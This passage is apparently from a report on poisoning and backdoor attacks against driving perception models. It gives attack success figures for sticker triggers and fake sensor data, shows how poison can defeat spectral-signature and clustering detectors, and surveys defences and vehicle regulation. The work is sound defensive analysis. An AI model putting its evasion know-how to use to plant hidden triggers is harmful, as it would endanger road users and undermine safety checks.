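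*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shows in closed-loop simulation how wrong forecasts can lead to dangerous driving. The attacker sends false data to a car that shares sensor information with other vehicles, which corrupts the car's forecasts without poisoning its training. The car braked needlessly on nine of 12 roads and lost an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52 per cent of its speed, within a second. In another test, the false data made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's lane. The car braked late in four of ten cases, leaving less than 1.5 seconds before a collision instead of 2.6. In the other six, the attack did not delay braking.

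A safety driver has little time to correct a missed stop sign. In the 50 km/h example, the car should start braking 32 metres before the stop line. A driver who takes over one second later has about 18 metres left and must brake at 5.3 m/s². A delay of 1.5 seconds raises this to 8.5 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. A driver who knows the junction or sees the sign may react in time, but one who trusts the car may not. An attentive driver could notice stickers on the sign, but some attacks give no such warning. Gupta and Passerone mention flickering light that is invisible to people but creates stripes in camera images, and patches that become active only in a car's headlights at night.

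The driver gets even less warning of a wrong forecast, because it becomes visible only when the car acts on it. If a car travelling at 50 km/h veers 5 degrees off course, it moves a metre sideways in about 0.8 seconds, enough to leave a typical lane.

When a car stops needlessly, the driver behind may be able to avoid hitting it. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least that speed multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap must be at least 21 metres. A driver following 14 metres behind would hit the car in front, unless it stopped gently enough that the driver could avoid it by braking harder.

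### Poisoned models that drove a vehicle

The sign-poisoning experiments described earlier tested classifiers on digital images, photographs or short videos, and none let a poisoned classifier control a car. Their success rates therefore do not measure how often a car would run a stop sign. The estimated effect of poisoned lidar data on decision making did not come from a driving test either.

Studies of other driving models also often measure only the model's output, not how a vehicle responds to it. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that a red balloon made a poisoned model recommend sudden acceleration in 92 per cent of cases, but the tests used the nuScenes dataset and images the team had collected. Wang, Liang and colleagues scored answers to questions about driving scenes, while *BadDreamer* measured the paths planned for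 recorded clips.

Chen and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in a simulator that replaced the car's sensors with ready-made information, so the test did not show whether real sensors would detect the triggering manoeuvre accurately enough.

The clearest physical test concerns lane detection. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes poisoned models that misjudge the lane's direction when a trigger is present. After training with false lane labels on 20 of 3,626 images, four types of model predicted directions that were wrong by an average of 16 to 25 degrees. In a version with correct labels, the team hid the poison with the image-scaling technique described earlier.

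The team tried this version on a small unmanned ground vehicle with a camera. The vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn, steered left and hit trees beside the road. The team also used a full-size Apollo car, but the paper describes a crash only for the small vehicle and does not give the number of runs. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned training data can make a real vehicle crash, but not how often.

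## Screening contributed data and limiting the damage

A developer who accepts outside data has several chances to stop a poisoned batch before it affects a vehicle. Suppose a new contributor submits 392 photographs of stop signs to a collection the size of GTSRB, which has 39,209 images. Every sign has a small sticker on it, and every photograph is labelled "speed limit". The batch amounts to 1 per cent of the collection, a rate at which the fluorescent-ink attack already worked about nine times out of ten.

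### Limits on contributors

Checking who sent the images is easier than checking the images themselves. If the collection accepts no more than 0.1 per cent of its images from any one account, this contributor can submit only 39 images per account and would need 11 accounts to submit the whole batch. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to obtain. A waiting period stops people who create an account for a single attack, as many OpenStreetMap vandals did. It does not stop a patient attacker, so accounts with a long history should still be checked.

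A cap on the whole collection does little to protect rare signs, because 39 images could outnumber the genuine ones in a small class. A separate cap for each class would help, but caps also exclude useful pictures from honest people, which matters on streets that only one or two volunteers have photographed.

### Hashes, signatures and capture records

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. To keep data intact, the guidance recommends that publishers attach a cryptographic hash to every raw file, and that users recompute the hashes on download and discard any file that does not match.

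For stored data, the guidance adds *digital signatures*, which show who approved a file because only the holder of a secret key can produce them. Someone signs the original, and anyone who changes it signs the new version. A log that allows additions but no edits records each change, including permanent crops and resizing. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

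These measures detect tampering after submission, but they would not catch the 392 photographs. The contributor added the stickers before uploading, so the collection computes its hashes from the altered files and every later comparison succeeds. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was hashed.

Signing pictures inside the camera narrows this gap. If the camera signs each picture together with the time and position, the dataset's maintainers can reject pictures edited afterwards. The NSA guidance recommends the related *content credentials*, which tie a file to information about its origin and edits, but warns that this information alone does not show whether the content is "true". A contributor could put a sticker on a real sign, or photograph a screen, and the camera would still sign the picture. Requiring signed pictures would also exclude all footage from cameras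 that cannot sign them.

### Checking labels and comparing pictures

The false labels are the easiest part of the batch to find. Suppose the developer assigns two of its 15 annotators at random to each picture and investigates every disagreement. Even if two of the 15 work for the attacker, the chance that both of them get the same picture is

(2/15) × (1/14) = 1/105,

so about four of the 392 false labels would survive. The price is a second label for every picture in the collection. If the contributor had used correct labels instead, the annotators would have nothing to disagree about.

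Software can reduce the work by selecting suspicious pictures for review. Besides looking for labels with a high loss, it can compare each picture with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and flag it if most of them have a different label. This exposes feature collision, the clean-label method described earlier. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, cites a test on CIFAR-10 in which the neighbour check found over 99 per cent of the poisoned pictures in two clean-label attacks. The check would probably miss pictures that stay close to their own class, such as speed-limit signs with a coloured rectangle.

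If the photographs include locations, the developer can group the ones that show the same physical sign. A sticker that appears in one contributor's pictures but in nobody else's from the same week suggests editing. The NSA guidance similarly proposes trusting a captioned picture from the web only if it appears on many different websites. Both comparisons require independent pictures, and many streets have none.

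Checking recorded movements against limits on speed, acceleration and lane position removes impossible paths but does not catch a fake hard stop that is plausible. Messaoud and colleagues recommend that companies also routinely inspect their datasets by hand.

### Spectral signatures

If the batch passes these checks, the developer can train a trial model on the whole collection and examine the model for signs of poisoning. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, before choosing a class. The model classifies both genuine speed-limit signs and poisoned stop signs as speed-limit signs, but it relies on the digits for the former and the sticker for the latter, so their representations may differ even though their labels match.

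Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this difference into a procedure:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(xᵢ) of all images with that label and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², which is high if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
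5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch.

The developer has to estimate the largest number of poisoned images that a class could contain, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups reliably if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. At a share of 5 per cent, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1 per cent about 24.5σ. The method can also work with smaller distances, but the formula suggests why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

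The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark. In most tests, the method removed all but a few of them. In the least successful test with the main model, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack's success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. The rate was 1.2 per cent for a model trained without the mislabelled images.

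The method requires a second training run and discards a lot of clean data. With an estimate of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. This did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a dataset may have too few images of a rare sign to lose that many.

The results for traffic signs are worse. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports that spectral signatures removed less than 30 per cent of the poisoned samples in GTSRB while discarding 15 per cent of the samples examined. Spectral signatures can also miss every poisoned image when the labels look correct. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a class of 800 images contained 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests none of these were among the 135 images with the highest scores.

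The best settings also depend on the poisoning rate, which the developer does not know. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tested models that process program code, reports that the usual setting was not the best in about two-thirds of attacks. Using more than ten directions worked better at low poisoning rates, and three or fewer worked better at high ones.

### Activation clustering

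In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues start from the same idea but divide the images into groups instead of ranking them. They record the values in the network's last hidden layer for every training image, sort the images by label and compress each list of values to ten numbers. The *k-means* algorithm then splits the images with each label into two groups, placing each image in the group whose centre is nearer.

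K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the developer must decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In the team's tests, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new model without one of the groups and have it classify that group's images. When the team had mislabelled stop signs and speed limits as warning signs, the new model assigned only 1 per cent of the poisoned group to the warning class, compared with all of a clean group.

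The experiments included an attack almost identical to the one in the 392 photographs. The team added an imitation Post-it note to images of American stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. Clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones without error, both when they made up 15 per cent of a class and when they made up 33 per cent. The team could not test the method at 10 per cent or less because the backdoor did not form. The paper also suggests showing a reviewer a mosaic of each group, in which stop signs with notes on them are obvious among images labelled "speed limit".

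### Attacks that defeat both detectors

An attacker can sometimes evade both spectral signatures and activation clustering by adding more poisoned data. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two detectors on CIFAR-10 with a small square as the trigger.

| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success | Spectral score: chance that a poisoned image ranks above a clean one | Clustering: poisoned images found |
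|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 81.1% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 0% |

Attack success is the share of test images with the square that the model assigned to the attacker's class. At 10 per cent, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of five runs, and the spectral score did little better than chance.

The second column explains much of this. Ten per cent of the dataset is 5,000 images, and adding them to a class with 5,000 genuine ones makes half the class poison. Tamang's program treats a group as suspicious only if it makes up no more than 35 per cent of its class, which keeps the program from flagging every clean class. When half the class is poisoned, neither group is small enough. The spectral score probably fails for a similar reason, because the average lies midway between two groups of equal size.

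The same could happen at a much lower poisoning rate if the attacker chose a rare class. If the 392 photographs were added to a speed-limit class with 400 genuine images, almost half the class would be poisoned. A developer could notice that the class had nearly doubled, but only by comparing it with an earlier version of the dataset or a known count of signs. Clustering also produced false alarms on clean data, flagging at least 3 per cent of the images in two of the five runs.

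Other attacks prevent the two groups from forming. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks in which some of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with features of the object. The trigger is also weaker and more varied in the training data than in the later attack, and this scatters the poisoned images among the clean ones. These attacks got past both detectors and kept a high success rate, although the attacker controlled only a small part of the data and none of the training.

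According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), triggers that differ from image to image can also avoid leaving strong traces. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoors always requires assumptions about the data or the attack. A developer is therefore better off combining checks that rest on different assumptions than tuning a single check.

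### Training many models and taking a vote

The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This may not work if a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data, and the experiments on language models suggest that it does. The guidance also recommends combining several models, and one version of this method has a mathematical guarantee.

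*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on the image's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. The models then vote on each new image. Since each training image belongs to only one part, an inserted image can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 250 models classify a sign, and 180 vote "stop" and 70 "speed limit". In the worst case, every inserted image turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote. After 54 such images the result is 126 to 124, and "stop" still wins. One more makes it 125 to 125, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number in the dataset's list, which could be the speed limit. In general, the answer is safe against

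⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋ changes,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here (180 − 70 − 1) / 2 = 54.5, which gives 54.

The guarantee covers 54 images, or 0.14 per cent of the 39,209, so the batch of 392 is about seven times too large. It covers only 27 altered images, because altering an existing image counts as two changes: it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. The guarantee also only preserves the answer that clean data would have produced, so if models trained on clean data misclassify a sign with a sticker, the vote will also be wrong.

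The 250 models are hypothetical. With GTSRB, each would learn from about 157 images, fewer than four for each of the 43 classes. Levine and Feizi tested smaller numbers of models on this dataset:

| Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Ordinary training achieves over 99 per cent accuracy on GTSRB, whereas the vote of 50 models misclassifies about one sign in nine. More models could in theory tolerate more poisoned data, but with 100, each model learned so little that they rarely agreed.

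The guarantee is much more useful if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. 400 models trained this way reached 95.8 per cent accuracy and, for at least half of the test images, tolerated 176 false labels. This version covers a dishonest annotator who cannot edit the pictures, but not a contributor who supplies them.

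The extra computation comes mainly after training. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks for the separate models, since each has less to learn. Training 16 of these networks on 1.28 million small pictures took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size model. But classifying 50,000 pictures took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6, and a vehicle would need the extra computation for every camera frame.

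Researchers have since strengthened the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image in several models in a way that tolerates more poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates tighter limits for false labels by accounting for how each model learns, and reports that splitting the data into a few parts can protect better than splitting it into very many. The voting itself may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, without a full proof, that the method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models use their data as efficiently as possible.

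A developer could also assign images to parts by contributor instead of by content. One account could then affect only one vote however many images it uploaded, and the guarantee in the example would cover 54 malicious accounts instead of 54 images. The parts would vary more in size, and the protection would depend on how hard it is to open extra accounts.

### Tests on the finished model

Trigger search examines the model rather than the data, so a developer can also use it on a downloaded model. For each class, it uses optimisation to look for the smallest mark that makes the model assign pictures of other signs to that class. Most classes need a large mark, but a backdoored class may need one only the size of a sticker. As *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) explains, the method flags classes with unusually small marks.

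With 43 classes, this takes 43 searches. The method can miss large triggers, such as a coloured filter over the whole lens, and because it looks for marks on pictures, it cannot find a trigger that consists of another car's manoeuvre. *Quantization Blindspots* also reports that compressing a model can break backdoor defences. A developer that compresses its model to fit a vehicle's computer should therefore test both the full and compressed versions.

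A simpler test is to put stickers, tape and paint on signs and see how the model classifies them. If it correctly classifies 200 independent pictures of signs with one kind of mark, its true error rate for that mark is probably below 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. This rule of thumb gives about 95 per cent confidence. The result does not apply to other marks, and no developer can test every possible mark. Marks also cause some errors in clean models, so the developer needs a model trained on trusted data for comparison.

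The developer can then release the model in stages, first running it in the background while the current model drives, then installing it in a small number of cars. This should reveal a general loss of accuracy before it affects the whole fleet. A backdoor may go undetected, because the attacker can wait for the full release before putting the trigger on a sign.

Monitoring after release has a similar weakness if it tracks only averages. According to the NSA guidance, a gradual decline in performance is more likely to come from changing conditions, and an abrupt one from an attack. A backdoor that affects one junction may cause neither kind of decline in the average. Local disagreements are more informative, for example when several cars detect a speed limit sign where the map and earlier drives show a stop sign.

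If the cars store pictures of such places, the developer can examine them with a check that would be too slow to run on the road. The check blends each suspicious picture with many others and classifies the results. An ordinary sign soon becomes unrecognisable, but a trigger tends to produce the same answer every time. *Quantization Blindspots* uses 100 altered versions of each picture, so a camera running at ten frames a second would require 1,000 classifications a second. *TED-LaST* (2025) warns that attackers can also design triggers that reduce this difference.

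### Tracing the poison and repairing the model

Once the developer has a picture of the trigger, it can search the training data for the same mark. It can then use provenance records to trace the marked images to the contributor, that person's other uploads, and every dataset version and model that used them. This is the main practical reason to keep such records. Without them, the developer might have to discard everything from the same platform or supplier.

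In the meantime, the cars need a safe substitute. An earlier model is suitable only if its training data did not include the batch. The developer could also make the cars stop wherever the map shows a stop sign, though this would cause some unnecessary stops.

The most thorough repair is to remove the poisoned images and retrain the model from scratch. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested a faster method, correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing training on them. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the whole dataset to train a new model. In a test with a third of the data poisoned, error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35 per cent to at most 1.6 per cent. To use this method, the developer must first find the poisoned images and know their correct labels.

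Continuing to train on clean data alone is less reliable, as shown by the backdoor that partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. Another repair removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues point out that this requires a trusted set of images and lowers the model's accuracy. Changing the colours of the training images, described earlier, is a repair for faint noise rather than a visible sticker. After any repair, the developer can now test the model against the actual trigger, but the same contributor may have planted a second one.

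### Data from the developer's own fleet

A company that records all its own data avoids most of the problems at intake. Outsiders cannot upload photographs, and the company chooses the cameras, can digitally sign each recording in the car, and knows which route the car took. Its cars may also pass the same sign on many different days, which provides the independent pictures that volunteer platforms often lack.

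But a fleet also records altered roadside signs. These recordings are genuine, so their hashes and signatures are valid. If annotators label an altered stop sign as "stop", the pictures will probably make the model more robust. The danger is greater if the company uses an existing model to label new recordings automatically. A sticker that fools this model would add pictures of a stop sign labeled "speed limit" to the training data. If cars passed the sign 100 times and kept 30 pictures each time, one sticker would produce 3,000 mislabeled pictures.

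Limiting the number of pictures per physical sign is therefore as important for a fleet as limiting the number per contributor is for a public collection. If the company kept only 30 pictures of each sign, as the GTSRB team did, the altered sign would produce 30 poisoned images instead of 3,000. The company could also send a human annotator any picture whose automatic label differed from the map or from earlier recordings of the same place.

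A company with its own fleet still needs to check labels and test the finished model, because it may use outside labellers and pretrained models.

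## What safety standards and regulators require of training data

The European Union's AI Act deals with data poisoning more directly than other laws that bear on vehicles, but the relevant article does not apply directly to cars that need official approval before sale. Developers are instead bound by broader rules on cybersecurity, software updates and safety management. Voluntary standards cover datasets in more detail, mainly to prevent honest mistakes.

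### Voluntary standards

Vehicle engineers rely heavily on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These are not laws, but a developer can use them to show an authority that its methods are sound, and a carmaker can require suppliers by contract to follow them.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and comes closest to a standard for training data. It sets out a dataset life cycle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes such a cycle, which runs from requirements and design through safety analysis and validation to maintenance. The developer links each safety requirement for the AI to a requirement for the dataset, and can trace the links in both directions. For example, if a car must recognise stop signs in heavy rain, the dataset needs enough pictures of wet stop signs. If the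 developer later removes a suspicious batch of those pictures, they can use the link to find which safety requirement to check again.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, summarises the standard's scope as performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. A typical case is a sign reader that fails in low sun. A backdoored model looks similar from the outside, because the computer runs as designed and still gives the wrong answer. But ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard. Under that standard, engineers list what an attacker might target, estimate how harmful and how feasible each attack would be, and then choose and test countermeasures.

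### Between safety and security

Poisoning can escape both safety and security analysis. A safety team checks whether the dataset contains enough dirty, distant and damaged signs, and estimates error rates from test images. This works for errors that occur by chance, but an attacker chooses when to trigger a backdoor. A security team looks for ways into the car's network or software. If it focuses on protecting the finished model, it may add a digital signature, which can reveal later tampering but not poisoning that happened before the model was signed.

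Research on vehicle security has a similar history. Gupta and Passerone list earlier surveys, including one from 2021 on attacks against in-vehicle networks and the radio links between vehicles and their surroundings, and one from 2024 that covers data poisoning in transport systems. Their own survey treats data as a separate point of attack, alongside the model and its inputs.

Gao makes the same criticism of regulation in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Gao argues that the rules concentrate on the vehicle and its components and neglect outside threats. Gao's experiments concern evasion attacks, but the criticism applies at least as well to poisoning, which does its damage before there is a vehicle to inspect.

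A developer can close the gap by listing the training set as a target in its security analysis and basing its dataset requirements on the results. This may take some improvisation, since *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 remain difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, writes the United Nations' vehicle rules. Many of its regulations work through *type approval*, in which a national authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU makes some UN regulations compulsory for type approval and accepts others as alternatives to its own rules. The United States and China do not take part in this system of mutual approval.

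UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires the manufacturer to run a system for managing cyber risks and to assess the risks of each vehicle type. Under paragraph 7.3.3, the assessment must cover a list of threats in Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". The list mostly concerns servers, communication channels, updates and the vehicle's own data and code. One entry covers parts or supplies compromised to enable an attack, which arguably includes a backdoored pretrained model. Poisoned public photographs fit that entry less clearly, but they would probably count as a relevant risk for a manufacturer that trains on them.

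The regulation also requires manufacturers to manage their dependence on "contracted suppliers" and service providers. This covers a labelling company. A volunteer who uploads dashcam pictures has no contract with anyone in the supply chain, so the manufacturer has to address the risk from those pictures through the general assessment.

*Governable Individuals* (2026) records that UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, has been in force since 22 January 2021. The regulation affects how quickly a developer can repair a poisoned model. According to a UN paper on AI summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which the developer must validate and assess again before installing it as a controlled update.

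Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to record which approved software each vehicle type runs, but not to keep the provenance records that link a poisoned batch of data to the software versions trained on it.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

WP.29 adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the rules as having two legal routes to the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use mutual type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

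Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027, which agrees with the start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

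The rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above, which let the driver look away from the road at least some of the time. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so they exclude many of the cars that read signs today.

The manufacturer must use a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft had no single performance threshold. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

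This approach could help with poisoning because an assessor can ask how the developer knows its training data is genuine. But no fixed test requires that question, so an assessor could overlook it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that in November 2023 a UN working party under WP.29 identified a potential need to add data management to its assessment methods. The 2026 guidance covers simulation, safety cases and monitoring after release, but its published summary does not list training data as a separate topic. A more explicit requirement could still follow, since the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation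 of the technology.

### The AI Act and its exemption for vehicles

*Article 15* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI. Paragraph 5 calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers poisoned pretrained components, so a developer could not ignore a backdoor in a model it downloaded.

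Article 15 sets no poisoning rate that a model must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of applying these provisions and is meant to inform the technical standards that will supply the detail. It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. Paragraph 5 begins with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", which may not include contributors and labellers, since they have permission to supply data. The sentence on poisoning has no such limit, so it more naturally covers them too.

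Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), adds duties on data governance. These include documented practices for "data collection processes and the origin of data" and for labelling and cleaning.

Most of these requirements, however, do not apply to cars. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the EU laws on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety. For high-risk AI in products under those laws, Article 2(2) states that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply", which leaves out Articles 10 and 15. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* is therefore only partly right to link the Act's duties on logging and risk management to automated driving, because the Act can classify a driving component as high-risk without imposing those duties on its developer.

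That wording dates from July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment kept the exemption from the original Act and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of such systems. It also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The requirements are supposed to reach cars indirectly. *Article 107* and *Article 109* oblige the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Commission does not have to copy those requirements, so it could adapt the poisoning clause or rely on Regulation 155 instead. Under the July amendment, vehicle laws are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The Commission had last changed its approval rules for automated driving four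 months earlier, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), so legislators evidently considered the work unfinished.

The duty covers only safety components. A sign-recognition system that controls whether a driverless car stops would qualify because its failure endangers people. A system that only displays the speed limit might not, since the amendment excludes functions that serve only convenience or user assistance.

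Until the vehicle rules change, the European Union's existing type-approval rules for automated driving apply. Besides performance tests, they require documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life. A poisoned dataset is one such risk, but the manufacturer has to identify it as one. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022 under a small-series scheme, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law. In 2026, the EU began allowing cars with automated valet parking to be approved in unlimited numbers.

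### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and withholding certain safety information or giving false information is an offence. That offence could matter to a developer that knew about a poisoned batch of data and did not disclose it. The Act has no separate rule on training data. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the main authorisation scheme was not yet operating in December 2026.

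In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to approve a sign reader before its release. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that the federal safety standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems and the states mainly govern how such vehicles operate on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has studied how 81 federal standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly automated ones.

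Federal policy in 2026 was moving towards fewer requirements. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a January request for comments on safety standards that may no longer serve a purpose. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required manufacturers to have a written cybersecurity plan, but the Senate never passed it.

The new global regulation does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own adoption process and can decline by giving WP.29 written reasons.

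NHTSA learns of problems mainly after they happen. Its standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and in 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting these reports for three more years in a streamlined form. A company that found a poisoned dataset before any crash would not have to report it under this order. The discovery could still lead to a recall, because a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, and a model that ignores certain stop signs would very probably be defective.

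China helped to draft the global regulation and is preparing stricter rules of its own. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will add detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. The text was complete and awaiting approval by June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the state portal China.org.cn. It includes standardised test scenarios and measures against over-reliance on the system. According to the same report, more than 60 per cent of new Chinese cars have advanced driver assistance.

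China's provisions on driving data, in force since October 2021, protect privacy and national security. They restrict the personal and sensitive data that vehicles can collect and require companies to store important data in China, but they do not address whether a photograph of a sign is genuine. A mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and resembles UN Regulation 155.

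### Evidence for a public image set

Suppose a company wants EU approval for a small series of driverless cars. It trained the sign reader on its own recordings and 100,000 public photographs from volunteers. No binding rule lists the documents to keep about those photographs, so the company has to compile the list from several sources.

| Evidence about the public images | Source of the requirement | Binding on this company? |
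|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment that considers poisoned images | UN Regulation 155, "any other relevant risk" | Yes, on a reasonable reading |
| Checks on any labelling company it hires | UN Regulation 155, supplier risks | Yes |
| Approved software version for each vehicle type | UN Regulation 156 | Yes |
| Argument that the sign reader poses no unreasonable risk | EU approval rules for automated driving | Yes, but without specific rules on poisoning |
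| Images used to train each version | ISO/PAS 8800, dataset management | No |
| Origin of the images and method of labelling | AI Act, Article 10 | Not directly |
| Measures to prevent and detect poisoning | AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly |

The last three rows matter most for finding a poisoned batch, but the company could leave them out without clearly breaking a rule. That would be unwise, because the argument in the fourth row would then rest on test results alone, and the vehicle rules may soon include similar duties.

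Some of the evidence may not exist. If the company used the Mapillary sign dataset, it could cite the published check of 5,000 images, but that check was designed to find honest mistakes and could not show who took each photograph or whether anyone had edited it before uploading. The company could record the version and hashes of its copy, screen the images itself, and explain in the safety case how much the sign reader depends on them.

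### What approval tests can reveal

An approval test would probably not reveal a backdoor. The UN method combines simulation, test tracks and public roads, but these tests, like a held-out test set, can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger is present. A simulator includes only the marks that someone has programmed into it, and a test track usually has clean signs.

Public roads offer a small chance. Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 happens to carry a mark close enough to the trigger, and the car passes 1,000 stop signs during the tests. The probability that it meets at least one such mark is

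1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

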